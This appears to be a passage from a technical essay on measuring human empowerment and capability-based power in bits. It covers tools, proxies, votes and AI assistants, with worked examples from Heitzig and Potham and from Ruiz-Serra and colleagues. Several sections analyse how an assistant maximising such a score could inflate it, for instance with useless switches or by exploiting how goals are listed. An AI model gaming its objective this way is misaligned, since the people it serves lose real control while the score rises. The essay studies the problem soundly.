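Philosophers disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts. Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that it isn't. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that it is, and that knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing that a particular way is a way to ride one. We can define a person's action set without settling this, because somebody who lacks the code and somebody who has never ridden a bicycle are both missing an action today. The practical difference is that learning to ride takes much longer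 than the seconds needed to pass on a code.

### What a person could learn

One response to the lock problem is to count only what people already know how to do. Gregor and colleagues say that empowerment should cover the options an agent knows how to use, but they add that an agent should look for states where it will have the most control after learning, not where it has the most now. Suppose somebody can do eight useful things in their home town and three in a foreign city where they have just arrived. Their present skills give them 3 bits of empowerment at home and 1.6 bits abroad. If they could do twenty things in the city after a year, they would have 4.3 bits there, but they would have stayed at home if they had chosen by their present skills.

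Counting every skill a person could conceivably learn brings back the lock problem. Anyone with a healthy voice can produce the sounds of a fluent speech in Mandarin, so giving one tomorrow would count as something they can do. A better approach is to treat learning as taking time. The state of the world then includes what the person knows, and practice is an action that leads to a state with more skills. Speaking fluent Mandarin would count over a horizon of several years but not over a day.

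Heitzig and Potham's framework can accommodate this, because their model of how people behave depends on the state of the world. They also expect, but haven't proved, that an AI system maximising their measure would teach people useful skills.

A list of skills also depends heavily on who writes it. Adding "go to the balcony" to the three destinations in the house raises the person's score from 1.6 bits to 2, while merging the kitchen and the bathroom into "stay indoors" instead lowers it to 1 bit. Primitive actions are less vulnerable to this because the number of cells the person can reach depends on what the actions do, not on how the modeller labels them.

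De Cooman and Suykens consider it an advantage that their car performs only the manoeuvres on its list, because this makes the car easier to trust. A similar list for a person would leave out everything they could improvise. It would also go out of date, because people lose skills they stop using, for instance when an AI system does the work for them.

Capability-based power does not require a list of skills if every possible outcome counts as a goal. The person on the grid could walk to any of the 121 cells if asked, so they would score about 6.9 bits, which seems right. The modeller needs success rates instead of a list, and these depend partly on how many alternatives the person has.

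### How many options a person can use

Heitzig and Potham derive their best menu size, which was about three for the error-prone person with the jars, from the Boltzmann rule. This is a standard model of imperfect choice in which the probability of taking an action is proportional to e^(β × value). Here the value is 1 for the option the person wants and 0 for the others, and β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses. With β = 3, they are e³, or about 20, times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one. If there are k options, each leading to a different outcome, the chance of success is

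C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

and capability-based power is log₂(k × C^ζ). Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives the best length:

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, this comes to about 19 options. The person then gets what they want 53% of the time, and the menu scores 2.4 bits. If they never made mistakes, it would score log₂ 19 = 4.2 bits. A menu of 364 options scores about 0 bits, the same as a menu with only one. With 1,000 options, the person gets what they want 2% of the time and the menu scores about −1.4 bits, although empowerment in the usual sense would be 10 bits.

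The score can be negative only because this example leaves the present state out of the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham's general definition requires every state to belong to at least one goal, and the person has already attained any goal that includes the present state. Adding one such goal raises the score to about 0.5 bits with 1,000 options and 2.7 bits with 19, so having fewer options is still much better.

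The result is more sensitive to ζ, the exponent that rewards reliability. At ζ = 1.5 the best menu has 38 options, but at ζ = 1 the score keeps rising towards 4.3 bits as the menu grows, so no length is best. The case against long menus therefore depends on how much weight the measure gives to reliability, as well as on people making mistakes.

The model also treats all wrong options as equally tempting, however the menu is organised. This is unrealistic for long menus. A dictionary has thousands of entries, but people can find the word they want because the entries are in alphabetical order.

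Suppose the 1,000 options are arranged in ten groups, each containing ten subgroups of ten options. The person then makes three choices among ten instead of one choice among 1,000. Suppose also that each choice follows the Boltzmann rule, where the value of a group is the person's chance of success after choosing it. If the extra steps carry no discount, the overall chance of success rises from 2% to 7%, and the score rises from −1.4 bits to 2.4. Empowerment is 10 bits either way, because the same 1,000 outcomes are available. Skills divide up a person's movements similarly. For example, someone who wants a glass of water decides to go to the kitchen before deciding which cupboard to open.

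## Tools, other people and institutions

Many skills need something besides a body. A blind person finds the kerb with a cane, an amputee picks up a cup with a prosthetic arm, and a commuter drives to work. A modeller who lists "drive to work" as a skill seems to have to choose whether to count the car as part of the driver or as part of the world the driver acts on.

### Tools

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a device can be part of a person's mind. They compare two people on their way to a museum. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he carries everywhere. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

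They name four conditions that make this conclusion plausible: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get the information, he trusts it automatically, and it is in the notebook because he consciously accepted it in the past. They are less sure about the last condition, because people might acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them.

These conditions concern beliefs, but a modeller could adapt them to tools for acting. A cane that its owner always carries would pass, as would a prosthetic arm that its wearer uses all day, but a rental car would not. Access doesn't have to be perfect. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep either.

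Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, object that being connected to something doesn't make it part of you. A pencil doesn't think that 2 + 2 = 4 just because a mathematician is using it, and the nerve cells that make a muscle contract aren't part of the muscle. They call assuming otherwise the coupling-constitution fallacy. To show that a notebook is part of a mind, one would first need to know what makes a process cognitive. They propose that cognitive processes must involve content that, unlike written words, doesn't get its meaning from social convention, though they admit that psychology has no settled theory of this. Piredda (2017) explains in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy* that they accept that a mind could in principle extend beyond the brain.

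Adams and Aizawa are right that a tool's connection to a person's mind does not by itself make the tool part of that mind. Clark and Chalmers can reply that their argument relies on the role the notebook plays in Otto's behaviour, not just on his connection to it. A modeller can calculate empowerment without taking a side in this dispute.

Suppose a prosthetic hand fails to close one time in ten when its wearer tries to close it, and never closes otherwise. The wearer has 0.76 bits of empowerment, the same as the climber whose grip sometimes gave way. Counting the hand as part of the person puts the failure inside the person, and counting it as equipment puts the failure outside, but the empowerment is the same because trying to close the hand works equally often. As with the paralysed patient's arm, the action to list is "try to close the hand".

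The same approach works for the step stool in the room with sixteen jars. If the stool brings four more jars within reach and is already in the room, the person's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3 over any period long enough to fetch it. If the stool is in a shop across town, their empowerment is 2 bits over the next minute and 3 over the afternoon, if they can afford to buy it. The modeller needs to know where the stool is and how long it takes to get, but not whether it is part of the person.

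Clark and Chalmers's conditions still matter because they affect how often a tool works. Suppose Otto's notebook contains the code for the six-digit lock. His capability-based power over the lock is 1 bit, the same as Inga's if she remembers the code. If he has the notebook with him only 80% of the time, he can open the lock with probability 0.8 and can always leave it shut, so his score is log₂(0.8² + 1²) = 0.71 bits. Clark and Chalmers also imagine a physically identical twin of Otto whose notebook has the wrong address. If the twin's notebook instead has one wrong digit in the lock's code, he scores 0 bits.

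Tools can also save time. In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about 1 second in the player's head but only 0.3 seconds with a button, including the time to select the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit, which Clark and Chalmers regard as a form of thinking. Whether or not it counts as thinking, pressing the button lets a player with half a second left check a fit that they wouldn't have time to check in their head.

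The boundary between person and tool matters if the measure counts only outcomes the person perceives. In the dark, someone wearing a prosthetic hand that has no sense of touch can't tell whether it is open or closed, so they have 0 bits of empowerment. A vibration that signalled when the hand was closed would give them 1 bit if the hand always worked. But if the hand has a pressure sensor that adjusts its grip without signalling the wearer, the modeller has to decide whether the sensor's reading counts as the person's perception. The remaining examples in this section avoid this problem by counting states of the world instead.

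Clark and Chalmers also discuss the objection that the real mind is only what a person can take anywhere, which they call the "Naked Mind". They accept that this portable core is interesting in its own right, but deny that it is the whole mind. A modeller can calculate empowerment both with and without external tools. The person in the stool example has 3 bits of empowerment with the stool and 2 without it.

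### People who act for others

Clark and Chalmers think that other people can extend a mind too. They say a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs, if the person relies on them and trusts them enough. But unlike notebooks, secretaries and accountants also make their own decisions.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes treated other people as a source of power. Having servants is power, he wrote, and so is having friends, because they are "strengths united". In a later chapter he distinguished the actor, who speaks or acts, from the author, who gave the actor the authority to do so. An agreement the actor makes within that authority binds the author as if the author had made it in person.

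Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one party can act through another in modern institutions. A company files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers. This requires the company to authorise the lawyers, and the people they deal with to recognise them as its representatives. Ludwig points out that some actions can't be done by proxy. For example, you don't butter your bread if someone else butters it for you.

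Representatives often have discretion. In Ludwig's example, a client authorises a manager to handle their investments. The client counts as buying and selling shares, and intentionally has their money managed, but doesn't intentionally buy the particular shares that the manager picks.

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, goes further and holds that the author of a representative's action is the person who authorised it, provided the representative stays within the powers granted. The representative is an autonomous agent, not an instrument. People can authorise only what they have the standing to do themselves, so somebody who doesn't own a house can't authorise an estate agent to sell it. Likewise, a person who orders a killing doesn't kill by proxy, because nobody can legitimately authorise a crime.

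This would be a poor test of ownership, though it may be a good account of authorship. A gangster whose orders to kill always succeed has options most people lack, and a measure of power should include them. But the investment client is the author of many trades they had no part in choosing. To calculate a score, the modeller needs to know how the helper would respond to each thing the person might say or do, whether or not the person has authorised that response.

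Suppose that in half an hour a person can walk to any of four addresses, and a hired driver can take them to any of sixteen, including those four. If the driver always goes where the person asks, the person's empowerment rises from 2 bits to 4.

The driver still chooses the route. Suppose the driver picks at random between two routes to each address. If the route counts as part of the outcome, there are 32 possible outcomes, but the passenger still has 4 bits of empowerment, because an observer learns nothing from the route about what the passenger said. Capability-based power is also 4 bits if each goal is just an address. If each goal also specifies a route, the passenger attains each of the 32 goals only half the time, so the score is log₂(32 × ¼) = 3 bits. A passenger who could also choose the route would have 5 bits on both measures.

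As with Ludwig's investor, the passenger intentionally goes to the station but doesn't intentionally take the ring road. The passenger can reach sixteen destinations only as long as the driver cooperates, because the driver can refuse the trip, stop on the way or go somewhere else.

Heitzig and Potham suggest that a person's power in bits could plausibly rise in proportion to their money if they use it to pay others to make independent choices in their favour. For example, someone who hires ten people to set one switch each as instructed can produce 2¹⁰ combinations and gains 10 bits.

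### Control, goodwill and luck

In *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen distinguishes two ways in which people can be free to get what they want. They have effective power if things turn out as they would choose, whoever brings this about, and control if they direct the process themselves. Sen thinks effective power matters a great deal in modern societies, where nobody can personally control everything that affects them.

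Clark and Chalmers's example of a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals shows the difference between effective power and empowerment. Suppose the waiter chooses from a menu of eight dishes and, without asking, brings the one the customer would have ordered. The customer has effective power over dinner. But if nothing the customer does that evening could change the dish, they have 0 bits of empowerment. They would have some over a longer horizon, because their earlier orders taught the waiter their tastes. If they can ask for any other dish and get it, they have 3 bits, even if they never ask.

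Capability-based power gives the same scores here. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain, a person's goal can affect the world only if the person acts differently because of it. So neither measure counts effective power that doesn't depend on the person's actions. They also don't require control in Sen's sense, since instructing the waiter is enough.

Sen also uses the example of public efforts against epidemics. If a town drains a marsh to get rid of malaria, the residents get something they would choose, though most of them have no say in the drainage and so no empowerment over the marsh. Their empowerment over the following years should still rise, because healthy people can work, travel and learn more than sick people. Empowerment measures therefore count the benefit without listing "drain the marsh" as something each resident can do.

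The philosopher Philip Pettit adds a condition in *Capability and Freedom* (2001), arguing that people aren't free to do something if they can do it only because somebody else is kind enough to let them or help them. His best-known example is a slave with a kindly master. The master may never interfere, but the slave is still at the master's mercy.

Sen replies in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) with the example of a disabled woman who can't leave her house without help. She can go out freely if volunteers always take her wherever she wants, or if she has well-paid servants who must obey her. Sen says that her capability is the same in both cases, but that only the servants give her freedom in Pettit's sense.

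Suppose she might go to any of seven places, which makes eight outcomes including staying at home. Her empowerment is 0 bits without help and 3 bits with either the volunteers or the servants. If the volunteers failed to turn up one day in ten, it would still be about 2.6 bits. But Pettit's objection would apply even if they never missed a day, because they could stop coming whenever they liked.

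A modeller could represent Pettit's condition by calculating the score for the worst thing the helpers are free to do. The volunteers are free to stay at home, so the woman would score 0 bits with them. The servants have to obey, so she would still score 3 bits. Taken literally, this rule is too strict, because servants can resign and taxi drivers can go on strike, so almost everyone would score little more than someone with no help from others. This score is still worth calculating alongside the ordinary one, because the difference between them shows how much a person depends on other people's goodwill. Sen similarly thinks that both ideas of freedom are useful and that neither should replace the other.

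In *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980), the political theorist Brian Barry distinguishes people who usually get what they want because they can bring it about from those who get it because events happen to go their way, for instance because most people around them want the same thing. He divides a person's chance of success into luck, the chance they would have had without trying, and decisiveness, the difference that trying makes.

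### Institutions and votes

Institutions depend on many people responding in predictable ways. Ludwig notes that a banknote works as money because people are disposed to use it as money. When these responses are reliable, a modeller can treat an institution much like a tool. For example, a person signs a cheque, and the payment follows as predictably as a car turns when its driver turns the wheel.

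Voting is different because the result depends on what everyone else chooses. Suppose 101 voters decide between options A and B by majority, and 100 of them toss fair coins. The remaining vote decides the result only if these 100 split evenly, which happens 8% of the time. A has a 54% chance of winning if the remaining voter chooses A, and a 46% chance if they choose B. If they had no vote and a coin toss broke any tie, A would win 50% of the time. In Barry's terms, when a voter who wants A votes for it, their 54% chance of success consists of 50 percentage points of luck and 4 of decisiveness.

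An observer who sees only the result learns almost nothing about how this person voted, so the vote gives the person only about 0.005 bits of empowerment. For capability-based power with ζ = 2, a person without a vote attains each of two goals half the time and scores log₂(2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham interpret such a score here as meaning that the person is powerless and "nature", or chance, has all the power. The vote raises the chance of attaining each goal to 54% and the score to log₂(2 × 0.54²), or about −0.78 bits.

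| Who chooses | Empowerment (bits) | Capability-based power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A person without a vote | 0 | −1 |
| One voter | 0.005 | −0.78 |
| Eleven voters acting as a bloc | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| All 101 voters acting together | 1 | 1 |

Acting together, the 101 voters can guarantee either result, so their joint empowerment is 1 bit. Their individual empowerment scores add up to only 0.46 bits, about as much as eleven of them would have if they agreed to vote the same way.

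For this reason, it can help to score groups as well as individuals. In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest defining a group's power by the goals its members could attain together, and basing the overall score on every possible group. With 101 voters there are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ groups, so a modeller would have to choose which ones to include. Any 51 voters could decide the result by voting the same way, but 51 strangers who can't talk to each other are unlikely to do so. Hobbes had a similar condition in mind when he wrote that the greatest human power is that of many people united by consent.

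Capability-based power can count luck as influence. Suppose each of the other 100 voters now chooses A with probability 0.6. The chance of a tie falls to 0.01, and one vote gives only about 0.001 bits of empowerment. But the voter's capability-based power rises from −0.78 bits to −0.05, because A now wins about 98% of the time however that person votes. Someone who wants A is lucky and someone who wants B is unlucky, but neither has much influence. A modeller can correct for this by subtracting the score of a person without a vote. The vote then adds 0.22 bits when the others are equally likely to choose A or B, and only 0.02 when they favour A.

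Authorship would again give a misleading answer. According to Ludwig, a legislature is a proxy for the citizens it represents, so citizens are in a sense agents of what it does, even though they don't vote on its laws. He extends this to people who join an organisation later, because by joining they accept how it works. A citizen might therefore truthfully say, "We passed this law." But if the modeller added "pass the law" to every citizen's action set as an action that always succeeds, each citizen would score 1 bit, about two hundred times what one vote among the 101 provides.

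### Two people and one clerk

Adding individual scores can also give too high a total. Suppose two people share a clerk who schedules a single meeting for them in one of sixteen time slots, and either person can tell the clerk which slot to use. If the modeller scores each person as though the other said nothing, each has 4 bits, for a total of 8. But the meeting can take place in only sixteen slots, so together they have 4 bits.

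Suppose instead that both give orders and the clerk tosses a coin to decide whom to obey. If the other person is equally likely to ask for any slot, each person gets the slot they want with probability ½ + ½ × 1/16 = 0.53. With ζ = 2, each has log₂(16 × 0.53²) ≈ 2.2 bits of capability-based power. Each person's empowerment is lower, at about 1.2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham's method gives the lower capability score if the model of human behaviour includes both people's orders, because it averages over the goals that other people might have. They also don't add people's scores together. Their formula for a population is

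P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over all the people, I is each person's power and ξ (xi) controls how much weight the formula gives to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, the two people have a combined score of 3 bits if each has 4, but only 1.2 bits if each has 2.2. The formula therefore doesn't prevent double counting if the individual scores are already too high.

The result also depends on whom the clerk obeys. If the clerk always follows the more senior person's order, that person has 4 bits of empowerment and the other has none. The clerk could also ignore both of them and pick any slot, so a modeller who scores the clerk separately will find that the clerk has 4 bits too.

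## Commands carried out by an AI assistant

An AI system can take the place of the clerk or the driver. The person types or speaks, and the system books the meeting, orders the car or moves a robot arm. These are AI-mediated actions. A modeller could include them in the person's action set, for example as "book a meeting". Alternatively, the action set can contain only key presses and sentences, which the person could produce without an AI system. The AI system then belongs to the part of the model that describes the effects of the person's actions.

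Ruiz-Serra and colleagues take the second approach. They define the channel from a person's action to the next state as

p(s′ | s, a) = Σ π(b | s) × P(s′ | s, a, b)

In this formula, s is the present state, a is the person's action and s′ is the next state. P is the probability of s′ if the person does a and the assistant does b. The assistant's policy, π, gives the probability that it does b in state s, and the sum is over every action the assistant could take. Suppose an assistant that has heard a request for jar nine fetches it 70% of the time and otherwise stays where it is. The formula then gives a probability of 0.7 that jar nine arrives.

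The person's empowerment is the capacity of this averaged channel. Averaging removes the assistant's actions from the channel, so the person would have the same empowerment if a conveyor belt delivered the right jar equally often.

### Sixteen requests

Suppose the person in the room with sixteen jars has twenty possible actions. They can reach for any of the four jars within range, or say one of sixteen sentences, each asking for a different jar. One of the four nearby jars is already on the table, and when no one else is in the room, asking for a jar changes nothing. The person can therefore choose which of the four nearby jars ends up on the table, so their unaided score is 2 bits.

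With an assistant that brings whichever jar the person names, the same twenty actions lead to sixteen outcomes, so the aided score is 4 bits. The extra 2 bits come entirely from the assistant's policy.

A modeller could get the same 4 bits by listing "put jar nine on the table" as an action that always succeeds. But if the assistant breaks down or starts ignoring requests, that score stays at 4 bits until somebody corrects the list, whereas a score based on the sentences used to make requests falls back to 2 bits.

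The horizon has to be long enough for the assistant to respond. In the formula, the assistant's policy depends on the state before the person's latest action, so it can act on a request only one step later. The aided score over a single step is therefore still 2 bits. In one of their examples, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues avoid the delay by writing the response into the rules of the world. The assistant only selects a mode, and in that mode the person's commands take effect immediately.

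The request must also leave some trace in the state, or the assistant would have nothing to respond to. If that trace counts as an outcome, a person can produce sixteen different recordings by speaking, whether or not an assistant is listening. Adding the four reaches gives twenty distinguishable results of a single action, or 4.3 bits, in either case. The examples here therefore count only which jar ends up on the table as an outcome.

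### What a command leaves open

Most requests are less specific than a request for a particular jar. Suppose an assistant can book dinner at any of 16 restaurants, at any of eight times and at any of eight tables, and that all 1,024 possible bookings are equally likely before the person speaks. If the person names only a restaurant, 64 bookings remain. The person has fixed log₂(1,024/64) = 4 bits, and the assistant fixes the other log₂ 64 = 6 bits.

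As with the driver's choice of route, the assistant's choice among the 64 adds nothing to the person's empowerment, which is 4 bits.

If each goal specifies a time and table as well as a restaurant, an assistant that chooses the time and table at random achieves each of the 1,024 goals one time in 64. The person's capability-based power is then log₂(1,024 × (1/64)²) = −2 bits. An assistant that always books the same time and table achieves sixteen goals with certainty and makes the other 1,008 impossible, which raises the person's power to 4 bits.

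So a modeller can't tell from a score of 4 bits that the assistant decided more than the person did. Finding that out requires a separate calculation of how much the request left open. More detailed instructions leave the assistant less to decide. If the person adds "at eight o'clock" and the assistant complies, the assistant chooses only the table, so the person has fixed 7 bits and the assistant 3.

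This split depends on which bookings were possible. If every restaurant has only one free table at each time, there are 128 possible bookings, and naming the restaurant leaves the assistant 3 bits to decide instead of 6. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much a choice matters to the person. In the original example, the time and the table account for 3 bits each, but a bad time could make the person miss the last train home, while they may not care which table they get.

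An assistant at the other extreme takes no commands but always guesses correctly what the person wants. Suppose the person's hands are full, and the assistant brings jar nine, the one they want, whatever they say or do. They have effective power in Sen's sense, but their empowerment is 0 bits, compared with 4 bits if the assistant obeyed requests.

Capability-based power is also 0 bits. The calculation keeps the assistant's policy fixed, so the assistant brings jar nine whichever of the sixteen goals the person has. This follows from the assumption, in both Heitzig and Potham and in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, that the assistant can't observe the person's goal directly. If the assistant instead guesses the goal from a glance that the person can control, the glance works as a command and belongs in the action set.

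### Buttons and commitments

Commands are of little use to someone who doesn't know them. Suppose the assistant has sixteen unlabelled buttons, each of which makes it bring a different jar, and the person gets only one press. With their hands free again, the person can also reach four of the jars unaided. Empowerment is 4 bits because there is a button for every jar. But anyone who wants one of the twelve distant jars has to guess, and gets it one time in sixteen, so capability-based power is only log₂(4 + 12 × (1/16)²) = 2.02 bits. Labelling the buttons raises capability-based power to 4 bits.

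Heitzig and Potham describe an assistant that can label each of its buttons with one of its own policies. Pressing a button commits the assistant to that policy from then on. If the person always presses the best button for their goal, the assistant maximises their immediate power by offering the set of policies that best covers the goals they might have.

An assistant with four buttons in the room with the jars should assign each button a different jar that the person can't reach. The person can then get eight jars and has 3 bits of capability-based power. If each button instead brought one of three distant jars at random, the four buttons would cover all twelve distant jars, but the score would be only log₂(4 + 12 × (1/3)²) = 2.4 bits. A policy can also respond to what the person does next, so a single button labelled "bring whatever I point at" would give the full 4 bits.

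A real assistant has too many possible policies to compare every combination. Heitzig and Potham suggest an approximate method based on cluster analysis. The assistant starts with one randomly chosen goal for each button and works out the best policy for it. It then assigns every possible goal to the button that serves it best, works out a new policy for each group of goals, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

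They also prove a more general result about commitments. Suppose the assistant can bind itself to any policy before the person acts, and the person is perfectly rational but thinks the assistant might do anything it hasn't ruled out. An assistant that maximises human power then does best to bind itself to the policy it would have followed anyway. The promise doesn't change its behaviour, but it lets the person plan around that behaviour. Empowerment gives an assistant no such reason to make promises, because the calculation doesn't include what the person believes.

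Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, model the person pessimistically, as someone who expects the worst action that the assistant hasn't ruled out. They say they chose this assumption because it rewards an assistant for labelling its buttons and keeping its promises, not because it is realistic.

The proof works best for simple policies. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an assistant generally can't communicate every detail of a complicated one. A person may therefore know what a button is for without knowing all the effects of pressing it.

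### Asking for confirmation

People also give commands by mistake. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person wants an assistant to do either A or B but says the wrong one 10% of the time. The assistant decides in advance how many times to ask for confirmation. Each answer takes one step and is also wrong 10% of the time. If all the answers agree with the original order, the assistant carries it out. Otherwise, the person and the assistant start again. The discount factor is 0.99, so every step of delay reduces the value of success by 1%.

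If the order and its confirmations take k steps in total, and ε is the error rate and γ the discount factor, the person's discounted chance of attaining their goal is

C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ(1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ))

The denominator accounts for the rounds in which the answers disagree and the person has to start again.

| Confirmations | Wrong action in the end | Discounted chance of success | Capability-based power (bits) |
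|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0.891 | 0.67 |
| One | 1.2% | 0.964 | 0.89 |
| Two | 0.1% | 0.958 | 0.88 |

Asking once is therefore best. A second confirmation prevents few mistakes, and the delay it adds outweighs that benefit. Heitzig and Potham wrote in their 2025 paper that the assistant would ask twice at the same error rate and discount factor, but according to the formula in the 2026 proof, it would ask only once.

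The best number of confirmations doesn't always rise with the error rate. At 20% the assistant should ask twice, but at 49% it shouldn't ask at all, because the person's confirmations are then almost as random as their orders.

The calculation assumes that the assistant considers only the person's power at the moment it sets the rule. If it also considered their later power, it would have another reason to ask before doing something irreversible, since the person can still change their mind until it acts. Standard empowerment gives no credit for asking for confirmation, because it ignores mistakes. An assistant maximising it with a discount for delay would obey immediately.

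### Rewarding a robot for responding

The assistants in these examples take orders because doing so raises the person's score. Salge and Polani's robot is designed to keep both its own empowerment and the person's high, but neither aim rewards it for staying where the person can use it. They therefore proposed a separate reward for responsiveness, human-to-robot transfer empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from the person's actions to the robot's sensors.

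In one simulation, the robot's sensors registered its own position, and a safety system shut it down if it came too close to the person. The person could therefore stop the robot by stepping towards it, which slightly raised transfer empowerment in a ring around the person. In another simulation, the robot copied the person's movements whenever it had a clear view of them. Transfer empowerment was high wherever the robot could see the person without being close enough to be shut down. Salge and Polani call this "operational proximity", because the person can influence the robot from a distance.

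Salge and Polani point out that the robot only has to respond consistently. If a person has four gestures and the robot can move in four directions, there are 24 ways to match each gesture with a different direction. Each way gives the person 2 bits of empowerment, even if beckoning sends the robot away. They expect people to learn the robot's pattern and use their movements as "proto-gestures" to direct it. People could plausibly learn the pattern for four gestures, but learning it for four hundred would be much harder.

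Transfer empowerment also depends on which sensor readings count. If the robot's camera image counted as well as its position, a person could raise the score by waving at a robot that never moved. The score measures responsiveness better when the sensors register only what the robot does.

### Useless switches and scrambled buttons

In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example of two control panels, the panel with seven useless switches scored 9 bits of empowerment, and the panel that could deliver any of the four goals scored 3.7. The person has the same action set in both cases, which is to go to any of four rooms, flip any of the switches or wait. Each goal is to enter a particular room. The assistant's policy determines whether the switches work or the rooms are open.

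With working switches, the person has eight distinguishable choices at each of three steps, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories. There are only 13 with open rooms, because the person can either wait throughout or enter one of four rooms at the first, second or third step and then stay there.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the switches score higher than the rooms whenever there are more switches than goals, and that the gap has no upper limit. With 31 switches and ten steps, the switches would score 50 bits and the rooms 5.4.

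Their other example concerns goal revelation, the average amount an observer learns about the person's goal from what happens. The person has two goals and a button for each. A press achieves the intended goal nine times in ten and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. The observer learns 1 bit when the press works and nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

If somebody swaps the connections behind the buttons, a person who wants A and presses the button marked A gets either B or a failure. An observer who knows about the swap can still tell what the person wanted nine times in ten, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits even though the person never gets it. If the two buttons are the person's only actions, empowerment over one press is also 0.9 bits before and after the swap. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues report, Reddy, Levine and Dragan pointed out in 2022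 that randomly rearranging a user's keys doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state.

Capability-based power detects both failures because it compares what happens with the person's goal. Changing a switch adds nothing to the score if nobody wants it changed, and neither does reliably delivering the wrong thing. With ζ = 2, the two buttons score 0.70 bits when they work and minus infinity when they are scrambled. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also prove that a high chance of attaining every goal guarantees a minimum level of goal revelation, and therefore of empowerment. This minimum is 0.53 bits when the buttons work. High goal revelation or empowerment does not guarantee a high chance of attaining every goal.

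This protection depends on the list of goals. If every arrangement of the seven switches also counted as a goal, the person could reach 63 new arrangements within three steps. They would then have about 6 bits of capability-based power with the switches, compared to 2 bits with the rooms. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a robot maximising capability-based power could exploit how the goals are chosen.

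The result for the scrambled buttons also depends on the proof's assumption that the person keeps pressing the same button for the same goal. Somebody who noticed the swap would press the other button and return to 0.70 bits. One wrong result reveals the swap when there are two buttons, but with sixteen scrambled buttons the person might have to try fifteen before they knew which one was for the jar they wanted. Minus infinity is therefore the right score for a person who trusts the labels, but it is too pessimistic over a horizon that gives them time to learn.

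### Tool or hired agent

Salge and Polani treat robots as tools, citing Asimov's view that his laws apply to the design of any tool, which should be safe, do what its user wants and not break. The assistant that fetches a named jar fits this description, because the person's request specifies everything that matters to them. The assistant that books dinner is more like Ludwig's investment manager. It carries out the person's instructions but makes most of the decisions itself.

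Heitzig and Potham's assistant also has more discretion than a tool. It decides how many options to offer and how often to ask for confirmation. Heitzig and Potham expect that it will usually disable a button that would destroy it. They also expect it to give people the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that they most probably won't. But unlike a hired driver, who also wants to be paid, it has no aim except the one its designers gave it.

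As with the prosthetic hand, a modeller can calculate a score without settling the classification. The classification matters more for judging how long the score will stay valid. A person who has used a cane for a week can predict fairly well how it will behave the next. A driver may respond differently if the pay changes, and an AI assistant may respond differently after its developer updates it. Binding commitments make an assistant's behaviour more predictable, like the cane's, as long as they also bind the developer.

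Unlike both, an assistant that maximises a person's score has a policy that depends on the action set used to calculate the score. It can raise the score by responding to the person's sentences if the action set contains them, but not if the set contains only the four reaches.

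## What assistance experiments have counted as the person's actions

Anyone who trains an assistant to raise a person's empowerment score must specify which actions count as that person's. Experiments have used thruster settings, steps on a grid and lines of code, and one used no actions.

### Steering a lander

In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) wanted an assistant that increases what people can do for themselves. Their example is a hallway blocked by heavy objects, where a robot could either clear a path or carry the person to the other end. They gave their assistant the ordinary reward for its task plus a bonus for human empowerment, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

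In Du and colleagues' first test, a simulated person walks across a grid towards a goal that the assistant can't see, and the assistant can move blocks that are too heavy for the person. The person can only step into free neighbouring cells. They scored a position by sampling 1,000 possible futures and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of person and blocks. If any blocks moved in these samples, the person's score would have included the effects of the assistant's actions, since the person can't move blocks.

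With four blocks around the person, the empowerment assistant got the person to the goal in every trial, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that tried to infer the goal was faster, at 2.6 steps, when it had to choose between only two goals, one of them correct. When it treated every cell as a possible goal, its success rate fell to 50%. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues about the goal.

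Du and colleagues also ran a study in which 20 people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft between two flags. The player has six actions, because the main thruster can be on or off and the side thrusters can push left, right or not at all. A copilot program, which isn't given the flags' location, chooses from the same six actions and overrides the player when it estimates that their choice would do much worse than its own.

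Empowerment takes too long to calculate during a game, so Du and colleagues used a stand-in. From each state, the program simulated ten random flights and measured the variance of the lander's final positions. Variance depends more on the distance between outcomes than on their number. A lander equally likely to end up at either end of a ten-metre line has a variance of 25 and an empowerment of 1 bit, while one equally likely to end up at any of eleven evenly spaced points on the line has a variance of only 10 but can have an empowerment of 3.5 bits. Random disturbances that nobody controls also raise the variance, so the stand-in works only if they are small and about the same everywhere.

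After 25 practice games, each participant played 50 games with a copilot trained with the bonus and 50 with one trained without it, in varying order. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17% of the time with the other.

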